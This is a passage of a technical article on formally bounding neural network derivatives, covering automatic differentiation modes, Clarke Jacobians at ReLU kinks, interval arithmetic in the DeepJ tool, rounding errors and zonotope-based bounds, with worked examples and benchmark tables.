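Forward mode needs one pass per input to compute the whole Jacobian, and reverse mode needs one pass per output. According to Baydin and colleagues, a pass takes less than six times as much computation as evaluating the function, and typically two to three times as much. They also timed both modes on a single-output formula from physical chemistry. With one variable, forward mode took 1.34 times as long as the function itself and reverse mode took 1.52 times as long. With 50 variables, reverse mode took 2.0 times as long and forward mode took 7.7 times as long, though the general estimate suggests a factor of 100 or more for forward mode. The drawback of reverse mode is its memory use, which in the worst case grows in proportion to the number of operations.

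For one perturbation parameter, such as contrast or rotation angle, forward mode is the better choice because it needs only one pass, however many outputs the classifier has. Laurel and colleagues chose it for this reason. With several parameters, they run one pass per parameter in parallel, and the values need to be computed only once because they are the same in every pass.

Reverse mode suits a network with many features and one score. Singh and colleagues used it on the income network to bound the derivatives for all five varying features in one pass. If the property concerns one feature and one output, either mode needs only one pass, and forward mode is simpler.

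Forward and reverse mode return the same derivative at a point, apart from rounding, but they multiply and add in a different order. Over a region, the same bounding method can therefore give a different range for each mode. Both ranges are sound, so a verifier can compute both and keep the overlap.

### Why the derivative program is harder to bound

Verifiers handle weighted sums well. The over-approximation comes mostly from nonlinear operations, and AD adds more of them. Singh and colleagues list three sources:

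- By the chain rule, every nonlinear function in the network requires an evaluation of its derivative and an extra multiplication.
- By the product rule, one multiplication becomes two.
- By the quotient rule, one division leads to four nonlinear operations. In the dual-number formula these are the products bc and ad, the square c² and the final division.

By their account, the derivative program can have two to five times as many nonlinear operations as the original. The tanh network has four, all tanh evaluations, and the program for its derivative with respect to x₁′ has ten, or 2.5 times as many. That program repeats the four tanh evaluations and adds four squares to compute the slopes 1 − tanh². In the second layer, it also multiplies two slopes by derivatives from the first layer, which vary with the input. The first layer needs no such products because the derivatives that enter it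 are fixed weights.

The added operations also share variables, which a bounding method can easily fail to account for. The slope of the sigmoid is σ(1 − σ). If σ ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, the slope is between 0.21 and 0.25. A method that bounds σ and 1 − σ separately gives a range ten times as wide, from 0.09 to 0.49. Each further layer multiplies such ranges together. Shi and colleagues face the same difficulty when they bound an extended computation graph that contains both the network and its backward pass.

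### Kinks and the Clarke Jacobian

The derivative program for a ReLU network needs a value for H(0). PyTorch and TensorFlow, the two most common frameworks, use 0, according to *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* (2021). The paper explains that this is tolerable in training because the network weights for which backpropagation doesn't return a true gradient form a set of volume zero. But if a neuron's pre-activation changes sign within φ, then φ contains points where the pre-activation is exactly zero.

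At those points, the result depends on which formula the code uses. *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) repeats an example by Bolte and Pauwels with two other formulas for ReLU: ReLU(−s) + s, and the average of this expression and ReLU(s). All three formulas give the same output for every s. With H(0) = 0, however, the slope AD returns at s = 0 is 0 for ReLU(s), 1 for ReLU(−s) + s, and 1/2 for the average.

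Choosing a different value for H(0) would not solve the problem. *Towards a regularity theory for ReLU networks* (2019) observes that no choice guarantees a valid generalised derivative, and two small functions suffice to show this. Let c be the chosen value of H(0).

- ReLU(−s) + s − ReLU(s) is zero for every s, so its derivative is 0. At s = 0, AD returns −c + 1 − c = 1 − 2c, which is correct only if c = 1/2.
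- ReLU(ReLU(s)) − ReLU(s) is also zero for every s. At s = 0, AD returns c² − c, which is correct only if c is 0 or 1.

A proof therefore has to allow every slope in [0, 1] at a kink, as the Clarke Jacobian does. For a function f that is Lipschitz near x₀, its formal definition is

∂ᶜf(x₀) = co { lim J(xⱼ) : xⱼ → x₀, with f differentiable at every xⱼ },

where J is the ordinary Jacobian and co is the convex hull, which adds everything between the limits. For ReLU at 0 the set is [0, 1], and for |x| at 0, where the limits are −1 and 1, it is [−1, 1]. Where the derivative is continuous, all limits agree and the set contains only the ordinary Jacobian. The clipping in the contrast example also creates a kink. The first pixel reaches its maximum brightness of 1 at α = 0.1, and its slope is 0.556 just below that point and 0 just above it, so the set there is [0, 0.556].

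Laurel and colleagues warn that one cannot obtain the Clarke Jacobian by computing a Clarke derivative for each input separately and placing the results side by side. One example is the function that clips x₁ to the range from −|x₂| to |x₂|. This function is 0 along both the line x₂ = 0 and the line x₁ = 0, so computing the two partial derivatives separately at the origin gives exactly 0 for each. But wherever |x₁| is smaller than |x₂|, the function equals x₁ and its gradient is (1, 0). Such points lie arbitrarily close to the origin, so the Clarke Jacobian there includes (1, 0), which the separate calculation misses.

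Calculating the range of each partial derivative separately can also overestimate the Clarke Jacobian. For |x₁ − x₂| at the origin, each range is [−1, 1], and combining them gives a square that contains (1, 1). But the gradient is either (1, −1) or (−1, 1) wherever it exists, so the Clarke Jacobian is just the line segment between these two points.

Extra members like (1, 1) do not make the verification unsound. Suppose a verifier finds, for each entry of the Jacobian, an interval that contains this entry at every differentiable point in or next to the region. The box formed by these intervals contains all the ordinary Jacobians at those points. Because the box is closed and convex, it also contains their limits and the convex combinations of those limits, so it contains the whole Clarke Jacobian. The intervals must account for a neighbourhood of each point, which the separate calculation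 along the two axes did not do.

Laurel and colleagues prove that the intervals computed by their method have this property. Their rules for sums, products and quotients yield sets that contain the Clarke Jacobian but may be larger. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) notes the same about the chain rule and adds that the soundness of several methods depends on it. For example, ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s) is the identity function, whose only slope is 1, but if both ReLU slopes at s = 0 may be anything in [0, 1], the chain rule gives every value from 0 to 2. *On the complexity of nonsmooth automatic differentiation* (2022) distinguishes the Clarke set from the set of results that AD can return when the slopes at the kinks are chosen freely.

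With H(0) = 0, AD itself returns a slope of 0 for this identity function at s = 0. If the property required a slope of at least 0.5, that value would look like a counterexample to a true property. An engineer who finds a violation exactly at a kink should recheck it at nearby points where no neuron switches.

### Why a slope bound still limits output changes

Singh and colleagues state the step from a gradient bound to a bound on output changes for differentiable functions. For functions with kinks, the step rests on Lebourg's mean value theorem. Let f have a single output and be Lipschitz on an open set that contains the straight line from x to y. Then there is a point u on the line, strictly between x and y, and a vector v in ∂ᶜf(u) such that

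f(y) − f(x) = v · (y − x).

The ordinary mean value theorem can fail when a function is not differentiable everywhere. For example, |x| has an average slope of 1/3 between −1 and 2, but its derivative is −1 or 1 wherever it exists. The Clarke set at 0 is the interval [−1, 1], which contains 1/3.

Suppose a verifier has shown that the j-th entry of every vector in the Clarke sets over a box lies between −Kⱼ and Kⱼ. The vector v in the theorem is one of these vectors, so the finite-step inequality from the previous section follows. For a network with several outputs, the argument applies to each output separately, and the point u may differ between outputs.

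### When AD differentiates the wrong function

A proof about the derivative program applies to the network's derivatives only if the program computes them correctly. *Understanding Automatic Differentiation Pitfalls* (Hückelheim, Menon and colleagues, 2023) describes errors that occur even when the AD tool has no bugs, because AD differentiates the operations that the code executes, and their derivatives may differ from those of the function the programmer intended.

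One of their examples is code with a shortcut that returns the constant 0 if x equals 0 and returns x otherwise. The code computes the identity function, whose slope is 1, but at x = 0 AD differentiates the constant and returns 0. Libraries for matrix arithmetic often contain similar shortcuts for factors of exactly 0 or 1, and every one-hot input takes one of these values. The error arises if the tool differentiates the code inside the library routine. Treating the whole matrix product as one operation with a known derivative avoids it.

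A lookup table causes a worse error. If a program computes the sine from stored values, its output is constant between table entries, and AD returns a derivative of 0 almost everywhere instead of the cosine. Goodfellow's staircase and any network that rounds its activations behave the same way. For such a program, a verifier that bounds only the slopes between jumps would prove any bound K, even K = 0, although the output jumps. The mean value theorem does not apply, because a function with jumps is not Lipschitz.

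Conditional branches need care for the same reason. Laurel and colleagues require the two branches to give equal values wherever the condition switches. They show that no algorithm can decide whether arbitrary programs meet this requirement, so the programmer has to ensure it, possibly with a checker that covers some cases. Networks built only from weighted sums, ReLU, maximum, sigmoid and tanh always meet it.

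Rounding can also affect a derivative more than it affects the function itself. Hückelheim and colleagues give the example of log(eˣ − 1), whose derivative is eˣ/(eˣ − 1). At x = 10⁻¹⁵ in standard double precision, the computed difference eˣ − 1 is about 11% too large. The logarithm is off by 0.3%, but the derivative is about 10% too small. A bound derived for exact real numbers does not cover such an error unless the verifier accounts for rounding.

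Before bounding the derivatives, an engineer should check the code for rounding, lookup tables, equality tests and loops that stop at a tolerance. Such a loop can stop after the value becomes accurate but before the derivative does, as Hückelheim and colleagues show for an iterative square root.

The next check compares the derivative program with finite differences at many points. With the symmetric formula (f(x + h) − f(x − h))/(2h), making h ten times smaller should reduce the disagreement about a hundredfold, until rounding error dominates. If the disagreement levels off earlier, the derivative is probably wrong. Hückelheim and colleagues detect a relative error of 10⁻⁸ this way.

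Comparing forward with reverse mode takes less work, since there is no step size to choose. In the tanh network, both gave 0.098 for the derivative of y₁ with respect to α. Agreement rules out many bugs in the tool, but both modes differentiate the same operations, so both would also give a derivative of 0 for the lookup table. PyTorch's built-in gradient test compares reverse mode with finite differences instead.

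These tests cover only the inputs and branches they execute. Random points almost never trigger the shortcut at x = 0, so the test points should include 0, 1, the corners of the region and any constant that appears in a condition.

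## Bounding the derivatives with interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic is the simplest way to bound a derivative program over a region. It replaces each number in the program with an interval that contains every value the number can take, and each operation with one that works on intervals.

| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| [a, b] + [c, d] | [a + c, b + d] |
| [a, b] − [c, d] | [a − d, b − c] |
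| w·[a, b], for a constant w | [wa, wb] if w ≥ 0, otherwise [wb, wa] |
| [a, b]·[c, d] | from the smallest to the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd |
| [a, b]/[c, d], if [c, d] does not contain 0 | [a, b]·[1/d, 1/c] |

ReLU, sigmoid and tanh never decrease, so each activation σ maps an interval [l, u] to [σ(l), σ(u)]. The slopes of tanh and sigmoid are largest at z = 0 and fall off equally on both sides, so the slope over [l, u] is largest at the point nearest to zero and smallest at the point farthest from zero. Let n and m be the distances from zero to these two points, with n = 0 if the interval contains zero. The slope then lies in [σ′(m), σ′(n)].

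| Activation | Slope over [l, u] |
|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 if u < 0, 1 if l > 0, otherwise [0, 1] |
| Tanh | [1 − tanh²(m), 1 − tanh²(n)] |
| Sigmoid | [σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), σ(n)(1 − σ(n))] |

The ranges for tanh and sigmoid are exact, so they avoid the overestimate that comes from bounding σ and 1 − σ separately.

For a network with k layers, the calculation has three steps. Capital letters stand for vectors and matrices of intervals, except for the weights W, which are ordinary numbers.

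1. Set H₀ to the input region φ. Going forward through the layers, compute Zᵢ = WᵢHᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ and Hᵢ = σ(Zᵢ).
2. Apply the slope rule to every entry of Zᵢ and put the results on the diagonal of a matrix Σᵢ.
3. Starting from the last weight matrix, multiply backward through the network: J = WₖΣₖ₋₁Wₖ₋₁ ⋯ Σ₁W₁.

Each entry of J is an interval that contains every value one partial derivative takes in the region. Gründler, Maibaum and Petersen give a recent version of this layer-by-layer calculation in *Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks* (2026).

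The tanh network from the background section, f = 2·tanh(x₁ + x₂) − tanh(x₁ − x₂), makes a short example. Let x₁ range from 0.1 to 0.3 and x₂ from 0.2 to 0.4. The pre-activations lie in [0.3, 0.7] and [−0.3, 0.1], so the slopes lie in [0.635, 0.915] and [0.915, 1]. The derivative with respect to x₁ is then in

2·[0.635, 0.915] − [0.915, 1] = [0.269, 0.915].

This proves a limit of 1 on the box. The true range is 0.279 to 0.840, so the bound is only slightly too wide.

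### Why the bound is sound

For any input x in the region, each coordinate of x starts in its interval. Every rule returns an interval that contains the result for all choices of operands from the given intervals, so if the operands at x lie in their intervals, the result at x lies in the returned interval. Applying this to each line of the program in turn shows that the derivative at x lies in the final interval. Since x could be any point in the region, the final interval contains every value the derivative takes there.

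Gründler and colleagues rely on a general form of this argument, known as the fundamental theorem of interval analysis. Suppose F is an interval version of a function f that gives exactly f(x) on a box containing only the point x. Suppose also that whenever one box is contained in another, F's result for the first is contained in its result for the second. Then for any x in a box K, f(x) equals F({x}), which is contained in F(K).

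For functions with kinks, Laurel and colleagues prove soundness one operation at a time, using the calculus rules for the Clarke Jacobian. For a product f₁f₂, every member of the Clarke Jacobian at x has the form f₁(x)·v₂ + f₂(x)·v₁, where v₁ and v₂ belong to the Clarke Jacobians of the two factors. Each of these four quantities lies in its own interval, so applying the product rule to the intervals gives an interval that contains every such member.

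### The running example

The running example has two ReLU neurons and two inputs that each range from −0.5 to 0.5, and the property to prove is |∂f/∂x₁| ≤ 3.

| Quantity | Interval bound | True range |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ = x₁ + x₂ − 0.6 | [−1.6, 0.4] | −1.6 to 0.4 |
| z₂ = −x₁ − x₂ − 0.1 | [−1.1, 0.9] | −1.1 to 0.9 |
| f = 2·ReLU(z₁) − 2·ReLU(z₂) | [−1.8, 0.8] | −1.8 to 0.8 |
| ∂f/∂x₁ = 2·H(z₁) + 2·H(z₂) | [0, 4] | 0 to 2 |

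Both pre-activation intervals contain zero, so both neurons are unstable, meaning their slopes are not fixed over the region. Each slope lies in [0, 1], so the derivative lies in [0, 2] + [0, 2] = [0, 4]. Because 4 is greater than 3, the proof fails and the verdict is "unknown", although the property is true. The lower end of the interval is 0, so the same bound does prove that f never falls as x₁ rises.

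A derivative of 4 would need both neurons to be active at the same input, which never happens because z₁ + z₂ is always −0.7. The interval calculation can't rule this out because it stores the exact ranges of z₁ and z₂ but not how they vary together. This is called the dependency problem. The simplest example is x − x, which is always 0, but for x in [0, 1] the subtraction rule returns [−1, 1].

The bound on the output is exact, because the output is largest when z₁ is at its maximum and the second neuron is inactive, and both happen at the corner (0.5, 0.5). So a method that bounds a network's output exactly can still give a bound on its derivative that is off by a factor of two.

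The error also affects anything computed from the Jacobian. To bound the Lipschitz constant, Laurel and colleagues add the larger absolute endpoint of each entry in a row of the Jacobian. Both derivatives in this example have the bound [0, 4], so the result is 4 + 4 = 8, while the actual constant is 4.

The problem gets worse with more neurons. Suppose a network has one hidden layer of 100 unstable ReLUs, and multiplying each neuron's weight from x₁ by its weight to the output gives 1 for half the neurons and −1 for the rest. The interval bound is [−50, 50] because interval arithmetic allows all 50 positive contributions to occur without any negative ones, and vice versa. Once every neuron is unstable, the bound depends only on the weights, so it is a global bound and enlarging the region no longer changes it.

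### DeepJ and its dual intervals

DeepJ, the first tool from Laurel and colleagues, does the interval calculation in forward mode. Every variable carries a dual interval [a, b] + [c, d]ε, which means that its value lies between a and b and its derivative between c and d. The rules are those for dual numbers, with interval operations in place of ordinary ones. The product, for example, is

([a, b] + [c, d]ε)·([e, f] + [g, h]ε) = [a, b]·[e, f] + ([a, b]·[g, h] + [c, d]·[e, f])ε.

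This takes 12 ordinary multiplications, four for each interval product. The storage per variable stays at two intervals however long the program gets.

The derivative interval of a minimum or maximum depends on whether the value intervals of its two arguments overlap. If they don't overlap, one argument is always smaller, and the minimum takes that argument's derivative interval. If they overlap, either argument could be smaller at some input, so DeepJ takes the smallest interval that contains both derivative intervals. ReLU is the maximum of z and 0, so an unstable ReLU turns z's derivative interval [c, d] into the smallest interval containing [c, d] and 0.

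DeepJ treats other conditional branches the same way, but it can sometimes tighten the bounds. If the condition tests a single input variable, DeepJ first cuts that variable's value interval at the threshold. For example, a program might return x² for x > 0 and 0 otherwise, with x in [−1, 1]. Without the cut, the slope 2x of the first branch would range from −2 to 2. With the cut, DeepJ evaluates that branch only on [0, 1] and gets the correct range of 0 to 2. It cannot narrow the incoming derivative interval this way, because the intervals don't record which derivatives go with which values of x.

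Branches are also the main risk to the running time. When a condition is undecided, DeepJ evaluates both branches, and each nested condition can double the work. In the worst case, the running time grows exponentially with the length of the program.

### The contrast example over a range

The previous section differentiated a small tanh network at contrast α = 0, for a two-pixel image with brightnesses 0.95 and 0.2. Laurel and colleagues bound the same derivatives for all α from 0 to 0.1. The contrast parameter starts as [0, 0.1] + [1, 1]ε, and the pixels are constants, so their derivatives are [0, 0].

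For the first pixel, the numerator 0.95 − 0.5α becomes [0.9, 0.95] + [−0.5, −0.5]ε, and the denominator 1 − α becomes [0.9, 1] + [−1, −1]ε. The quotient rule gives the derivative

(−0.5·[0.9, 1] + [0.9, 0.95]) / [0.9, 1]² = [0.4, 0.5] / [0.81, 1] ≈ [0.4, 0.62].

The quotient lies in [0.9, 1.05]. Clipping to a maximum brightness of 1 replaces any larger value with the constant 1, whose derivative is 0. Since the quotient can be above or below 1, the derivative of the clipped pixel gets the range [0, 0.62]. The second pixel stays well between 0 and 1, so clipping doesn't affect it.

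The table traces both pixels to the outputs. Its last column gives the true derivatives, which we can calculate directly because the example has only one parameter.

| Quantity | Value | Derivative bound | True derivative for α below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁′ | [0.90, 1] | [0, 0.62] | 0.450 to 0.556 |
| x₂′ | [0.15, 0.22] | [−0.43, −0.25] | −0.370 to −0.300 |
| x₁′ + x₂′ | [1.05, 1.22] | [−0.43, 0.37] | 0.150 to 0.185 |
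| x₁′ − x₂′ | [0.67, 0.85] | [0.25, 1.05] | 0.750 to 0.926 |
| h₁ | [0.78, 0.84] | [−0.17, 0.14] | 0.050 to 0.060 |
| h₂ | [0.59, 0.69] | [0.13, 0.68] | 0.447 to 0.495 |
| y₁ | [0.88, 0.91] | [−0.01, 0.19] | 0.098 to 0.099 |
| y₂ | [0.09, 0.24] | [−0.84, 0.012] | −0.427 to −0.385 |

At the kink at α = 0.1, the Clarke Jacobian extends the true derivative ranges to 0.014 for y₁ and −0.311 for y₂. So y₁ always rises with contrast and y₂ always falls, but the computed intervals can't prove either because both contain zero. The Lipschitz bound from the intervals is 0.84, about twice the true value of 0.43.

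The dependency problem widens the bounds at several steps. Because α appears in both the numerator and the denominator, the quotient rule widens the first pixel's range from 0.450–0.556 to 0.4–0.62. The exact derivatives of the unclipped pixels are 0.45/(1 − α)² and −0.3/(1 − α)², so their magnitudes grow together. When the network adds the pixels, the interval calculation pairs the largest value of one derivative with the smallest magnitude of the other. It also pairs the slope of 0 from clipping with the second pixel's steepest negative slope, so the interval for the sum includes both positive and negative values.

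### DeepJ on image classifiers

Laurel and colleagues tested DeepJ on ReLU classifiers for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs. For each dataset they trained a seven-layer fully connected network and two convolutional networks, one medium and one large, which apply the same small set of weights across all parts of an image. The large CIFAR10 network has more than 62,000 neurons and classifies 79.6% of test images correctly.

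The inputs to the analysis were parameters of image changes rather than pixels:

- Haze replaces each pixel x with (1 − α)x + α, which moves it towards white.
- Contrast uses the formula from the small example.
- Rotation turns the image by an angle θ and computes each new pixel by interpolating between old ones.

The largest ranges were 0 to 0.63 for α and about ±18 degrees for θ. The team also combined these changes in pairs. For each range, they bounded the Lipschitz constant of the class scores with respect to the parameter and averaged the bounds over 100 correctly classified images, or 10 for the combined changes.

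No existing tool could handle the image change and the network together, so the team built a baseline that multiplies a local constant for the image change, computed with DeepJ, by global constants for the input scaling and the network. The network's constant is the product of the norms of its weight matrices, so it does not depend on the input region.

DeepJ's bounds were smaller than the baseline's in every case, often by several orders of magnitude. Dividing the parameter range into equal parts and taking the largest bound over the parts reduced the overall bound further. The table gives median times in seconds for 100 images on the large CIFAR10 network, using a 14-core processor.

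| Method | Haze | Contrast | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepJ, whole range | 14.7 | 14.7 | 83.7 |
| DeepJ, 25 parts | 361 | 358 | 881 |
| Baseline | 0.05 | 0.07 | 66.2 |

The DeepJ step takes up most of the baseline's time for rotation. For large rotations, dividing the range sometimes saved time. The slowest run took 735 seconds on the whole range but 475 seconds when the range was split into five parts, because tighter intervals leave fewer branch conditions undecided.

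A product of weight norms is a very loose bound for a deep network, so a bound a thousand times smaller can still be too large to be useful. The plotted bounds for rotations of the large CIFAR10 network lie roughly between 10⁹ and 10¹². Even the lower figure allows a class score to change by 1 after a rotation of a billionth of a radian. The bounds for narrow haze ranges on the medium CIFAR10 network are far smaller, at roughly 10 to 100.

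A second experiment better shows how large a range interval arithmetic can handle. If the derivative interval excludes zero, the score has no local maximum or minimum in the range. The team searched for the largest parameter range over which DeepJ could prove this for the correct class, using 25 parts and averaging over 100 images.

| Network | Haze | Contrast | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.00097 | 0.0020 | 0.000067 |
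| MNIST, medium | 0.0078 | 0.018 | 0.0013 |
| MNIST, large | 0.00013 | 0.00076 | 0.000019 |
| CIFAR10, fully connected | 0.000062 | 0.000075 | 0.00000036 |
| CIFAR10, medium | 0.0042 | 0.0040 | 0.000044 |
| CIFAR10, large | 0.0000044 | 0.0000047 | 0.000000023 |

Haze and contrast run on a scale from 0 to 1, so the best result covers 1.8% of the scale and the haze result for the large CIFAR10 network covers less than 0.001%. Some of these scores may have a maximum or minimum nearby, in which case no method could prove a wider range. But on seven further MNIST networks with three to nine layers, the provable range shrank as layers were added, for all three image changes.

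### Rounding errors

The soundness argument assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. In standard double precision, 1 + 10⁻¹⁶ rounds to 1. If the true derivative is 1 + 10⁻¹⁶, a verifier can compute an upper bound of 1 and wrongly report the property as proved for K = 1. A violation this small is harmless, but rounding errors can grow. In the earlier example of log(eˣ − 1), rounding made the computed derivative about 10% too small.

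Outward rounding removes this gap by rounding every lower endpoint down and every upper endpoint up to the next number the computer can represent, so each computed interval contains the exact one. In the example, the upper bound becomes about 1 + 2.2·10⁻¹⁶, and the verifier no longer accepts the false proof. Processors can switch the rounding direction for basic arithmetic, but library routines for functions such as tanh may have other errors, so the verifier has to widen their results to cover them.

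The deployed network also differs from the exact one because it rounds, and parallel hardware may add the terms of a sum in a different order each time, which changes the last digits. DeepJ has an optional mode whose bounds hold for every rounding mode and order of operations. In tests by Laurel and colleagues, this mode took 2.8 to 4.1 times as long and changed the Lipschitz bounds by less than one part in 10¹⁰. For those networks, rounding could change the verification result only if the bound was almost equal to the limit. An engineer can reasonably explore with the faster mode, then run the rounding-safe mode once for the final proof.

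### How the bounds tighten on smaller boxes

Gründler and colleagues use interval Jacobians for a different purpose, to bound integrals that measure a network's error. When a network approximates the solution of a differential equation, analysts measure its error by integrating powers of its values and derivatives over the domain. These measures are called Lebesgue norms if they involve only values and Sobolev norms if they also involve derivatives. Sampling can only estimate the integrals. The team's algorithm, AdaQuad, divides the domain into boxes, bounds the integrand above and below on each box, and multiplies these bounds by the box's volume. Summing over all the boxes gives guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the integral.

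AdaQuad then subdivides the boxes that contribute most to the gap between the two bounds. If these boxes account for at least a share θ of the gap, and subdividing them reduces their contribution to at most a fraction ρ of its previous value, each round multiplies the total gap by at most 1 − θ(1 − ρ). With θ = ρ = 1/2, this factor is 3/4, so ten rounds leave less than 6% of the original gap.

The scheme works only if the enclosures tighten as the boxes shrink. To prove that they do, Gründler and colleagues track the width w of the intervals through each matrix product, using the inequality

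w(AB) ≤ ‖A‖·w(B) + ‖B‖·w(A),

where the norm is the largest row sum of absolute endpoints. Weight matrices have zero width, so all the width comes from the slopes. For a smooth activation such as tanh, the width of a slope interval is at most proportional to the width of the pre-activation interval, which is at most proportional to the width of the box. The width of the interval Jacobian is therefore at most a constant times the width of the box.

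The tanh network from the start of this section shows the effect for square boxes centred at (0.2, 0.3).

| Side of the box | Derivative bound | Width of the bound | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | [0.269, 0.915] | 0.646 | 0.279 to 0.840 |
| 0.1 | [0.423, 0.750] | 0.327 | 0.433 to 0.721 |
| 0.05 | [0.501, 0.666] | 0.165 | 0.509 to 0.654 |

Halving a box's side roughly halves both the width of the bound and the amount by which it is too wide. But the constant in the guarantee depends on the norms of the weight matrices, so a deep network may need very small boxes before its bounds become useful. The number of boxes is also an obstacle, because halving every side turns one box into 4 in two dimensions and 32 in five. Gründler and colleagues ran their numerical experiments in one and two dimensions.

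Their result for the Jacobian requires a differentiable activation, which excludes ReLU. If a box crosses the line where a ReLU switches, the slope interval remains [0, 1] no matter how small the box is. In the running example, a tiny box across the line x₁ + x₂ = 0.6 still has the derivative bound [0, 2], but that bound is exact and low enough to prove K = 3 on the box. The proof failed on the whole region because of the second neuron, which is inactive throughout the tiny box.

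For ReLU networks, Gründler and colleagues also give a test for whether a box avoids all the kinks. The set of inputs that produce a given pattern of active and inactive neurons is convex, so if all corners of a box have the same pattern, the whole box has it and the network is linear there. Each partial derivative is then constant over the box, and ordinary AD computes it exactly. The test needs one evaluation per corner, or 32 for five varying inputs and more than a million for twenty.

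## Tighter bounds with zonotopes

A zonotope reduces the dependency problem of interval arithmetic by recording part of how the variables move together. Every variable gets an affine form,

x = c + g₁ε₁ + g₂ε₂ + ⋯ + gₙεₙ,

where c and the coefficients gᵢ are fixed numbers and each noise symbol εᵢ stands for an unknown value between −1 and 1. The variables share these symbols, so ε₁ has the same value in every affine form that contains it. On its own, x ranges over c ± (|g₁| + ⋯ + |gₙ|). Together, the variables range over a zonotope, a polytope that is symmetric about its centre.

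In the running example, both inputs range from −0.5 to 0.5, so x₁ = 0.5ε₁ and x₂ = 0.5ε₂. The two pre-activations are then

z₁ = −0.6 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂ and z₂ = −0.1 − 0.5ε₁ − 0.5ε₂.

Their separate ranges are still −1.6 to 0.4 and −1.1 to 0.9. If we add them as intervals, the sum lies between −2.7 and 1.3. If we add the affine forms, the symbols cancel and the sum is exactly −0.7. The interval bound of 4 on the derivative did not account for this link between the two quantities.

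Weighted sums of affine forms are always exact, so all the error comes from nonlinear operations. The slope of a ReLU is particularly hard to handle because it jumps from 0 to 1. If a verifier replaces each slope with the interval [0, 1], it loses the link between the neurons again, and the bound on the derivative is still [0, 4]. The two tools in this section support smooth functions such as the sigmoid, but not ReLU.

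### What a nonlinear operation costs

Let x range from 0 to 1, so that x = 0.5 + 0.5ε₁. Multiplying x by itself gives

x² = 0.25 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.25ε₁².

The last term is not linear, so it doesn't fit into an affine form. The standard multiplication rule uses only the fact that the term is at most 0.25 in size, and replaces it with 0.25ε₂, where ε₂ is a new symbol. The result is x² = x − 0.25 + 0.25ε₂, which ranges from −0.5 to 1. The true range is 0 to 1, which plain interval multiplication finds exactly. A zonotope can give a wider range than an interval at a single step, even though it keeps more information for later steps.

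Treating the square as one operation halves the error. The Chebyshev construction, which Laurel and colleagues use for the exponential, the logarithm, 1/x and a smooth relative of ReLU called SoftPlus, draws a chord between the two ends of the curve and a parallel tangent on the other side. The curve lies between these two lines. The new affine form follows the line halfway between them, and the new symbol covers the distance to either side. For x² on [0, 1], the chord is the line x and the tangent is x − 0.25, so

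x² = x − 0.125 + 0.125ε₂.

Over a range of width w, the error term is w²/8. Halving the range therefore divides the error by four, whereas it made the interval bounds in the last section only about half as loose.

Each new symbol may also add a coefficient to later variables, so memory and running time grow with the number of nonlinear operations, and a derivative program has many of them.

### A smooth network with two inputs

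A small SoftPlus network shows how much survives. SoftPlus is ln(1 + eᶻ), and its slope is the sigmoid σ(z). With the weights rounded, one output of an example by Laurel and colleagues is

f = 0.707·SoftPlus(z₁) − 0.707·SoftPlus(z₂), where z₁ = 0.707x₁ + 0.707x₂ and z₂ = −0.707x₁ + 0.707x₂.

The derivative with respect to x₁ is 0.5·σ(z₁) + 0.5·σ(z₂). Both inputs range from 0 to 1, so each has the form 0.5 + 0.5ε, with its own symbol ε.

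| Quantity | Affine form |
|---|---|
| z₁ | 0.707 + 0.354ε₁ + 0.354ε₂ |
| z₂ | −0.354ε₁ + 0.354ε₂ |
| σ(z₁) | 0.652 + 0.056ε₁ + 0.056ε₂ + 0.041ε₃ |
| σ(z₂) | 0.500 − 0.078ε₁ + 0.078ε₂ + 0.013ε₄ |
| ∂f/∂x₁ | 0.576 − 0.011ε₁ + 0.067ε₂ + 0.020ε₃ + 0.007ε₄ |

Raising x₁ raises the first sigmoid and lowers the second, so most of the ε₁ terms cancel in the last row. The zonotope bound on the derivative is 0.47 to 0.68. Intervals give 0.42 to 0.74, and the true range is 0.50 to 0.67.

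### A construction for derivatives of any order

To get such bounds without designing a new method for each kind of derivative, Laurel and colleagues rewrite the network as a longer program in which every derivative is an ordinary variable. For second derivatives with respect to two inputs, each variable v of the original program becomes four: its value, its two first derivatives v₁ and v₂, and its mixed second derivative v₁₂. The line w = SoftPlus(v) then becomes

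- w = SoftPlus(v) and s = σ(v)
- w₁ = s·v₁ and w₂ = s·v₂
- w₁₂ = s·v₁₂ + s(1 − s)·v₁·v₂.

Derivatives up to order D need 2ᴰ variables for each original one. The program computes s = σ(v) once and reuses it in every later line. Recomputing it would give the same value at a single point, but in a zonotope each calculation would introduce its own error symbol, and those symbols could not cancel. Reuse lets the zonotope track how first and second derivatives vary together.

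The user chooses the derivative order D, the inputs to differentiate with respect to, and a set representation, such as intervals, zonotopes or general polyhedra. The representation needs sound rules for constants, the four arithmetic operations, the exponential, the logarithm, the sigmoid and SoftPlus. It can also use known signs, such as the fact that every derivative of the exponential is positive, to shrink a set. The team found that this step made the zonotope analysis slower without tightening its bounds, so they left it out for zonotopes.

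The paper proves that the rewritten program computes the correct derivatives at every point, provided the input derivatives start at the right values. It also proves that the whole analysis is sound at any order if each basic rule of the chosen representation is sound. One run covers at most D different inputs, so a network with five inputs needs 5 runs for all its first derivatives and 15 for all its second.

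The team measured the gain on a SoftPlus network with five inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 10 neurons, and one output, trained to imitate a polynomial of degree two. In each of five trials they drew a random input and let every coordinate vary by ±0.01. Averaged over the trials, the interval bounds were 4.20 to 4.76 times as wide as the zonotope bounds for the five first derivatives, and 3.92 to 6.98 times as wide for the second derivatives. Zonotopes took 0.014 seconds for first derivatives, compared with 0.009 for intervals, and 0.23 seconds for second derivatives, compared with 0.11. The boxes and the network are small, so these results are weak evidence about larger regions.

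A second experiment bounds how fast the class scores of a handwritten-digit classifier can change with the amount of haze α, the perturbation from the DeepJ tests. Each region runs from α = 0 to a maximum, which varies between 0.00006 and 0.63, and each bound is an average over 1,000 correctly classified images. The table gives the largest gain over DeepJ's interval method at any of these settings.

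| SoftPlus network | Largest gain over intervals | Time per image, intervals | Time per image, zonotopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers | 6 times | 2.9 ms | 2.8 ms |
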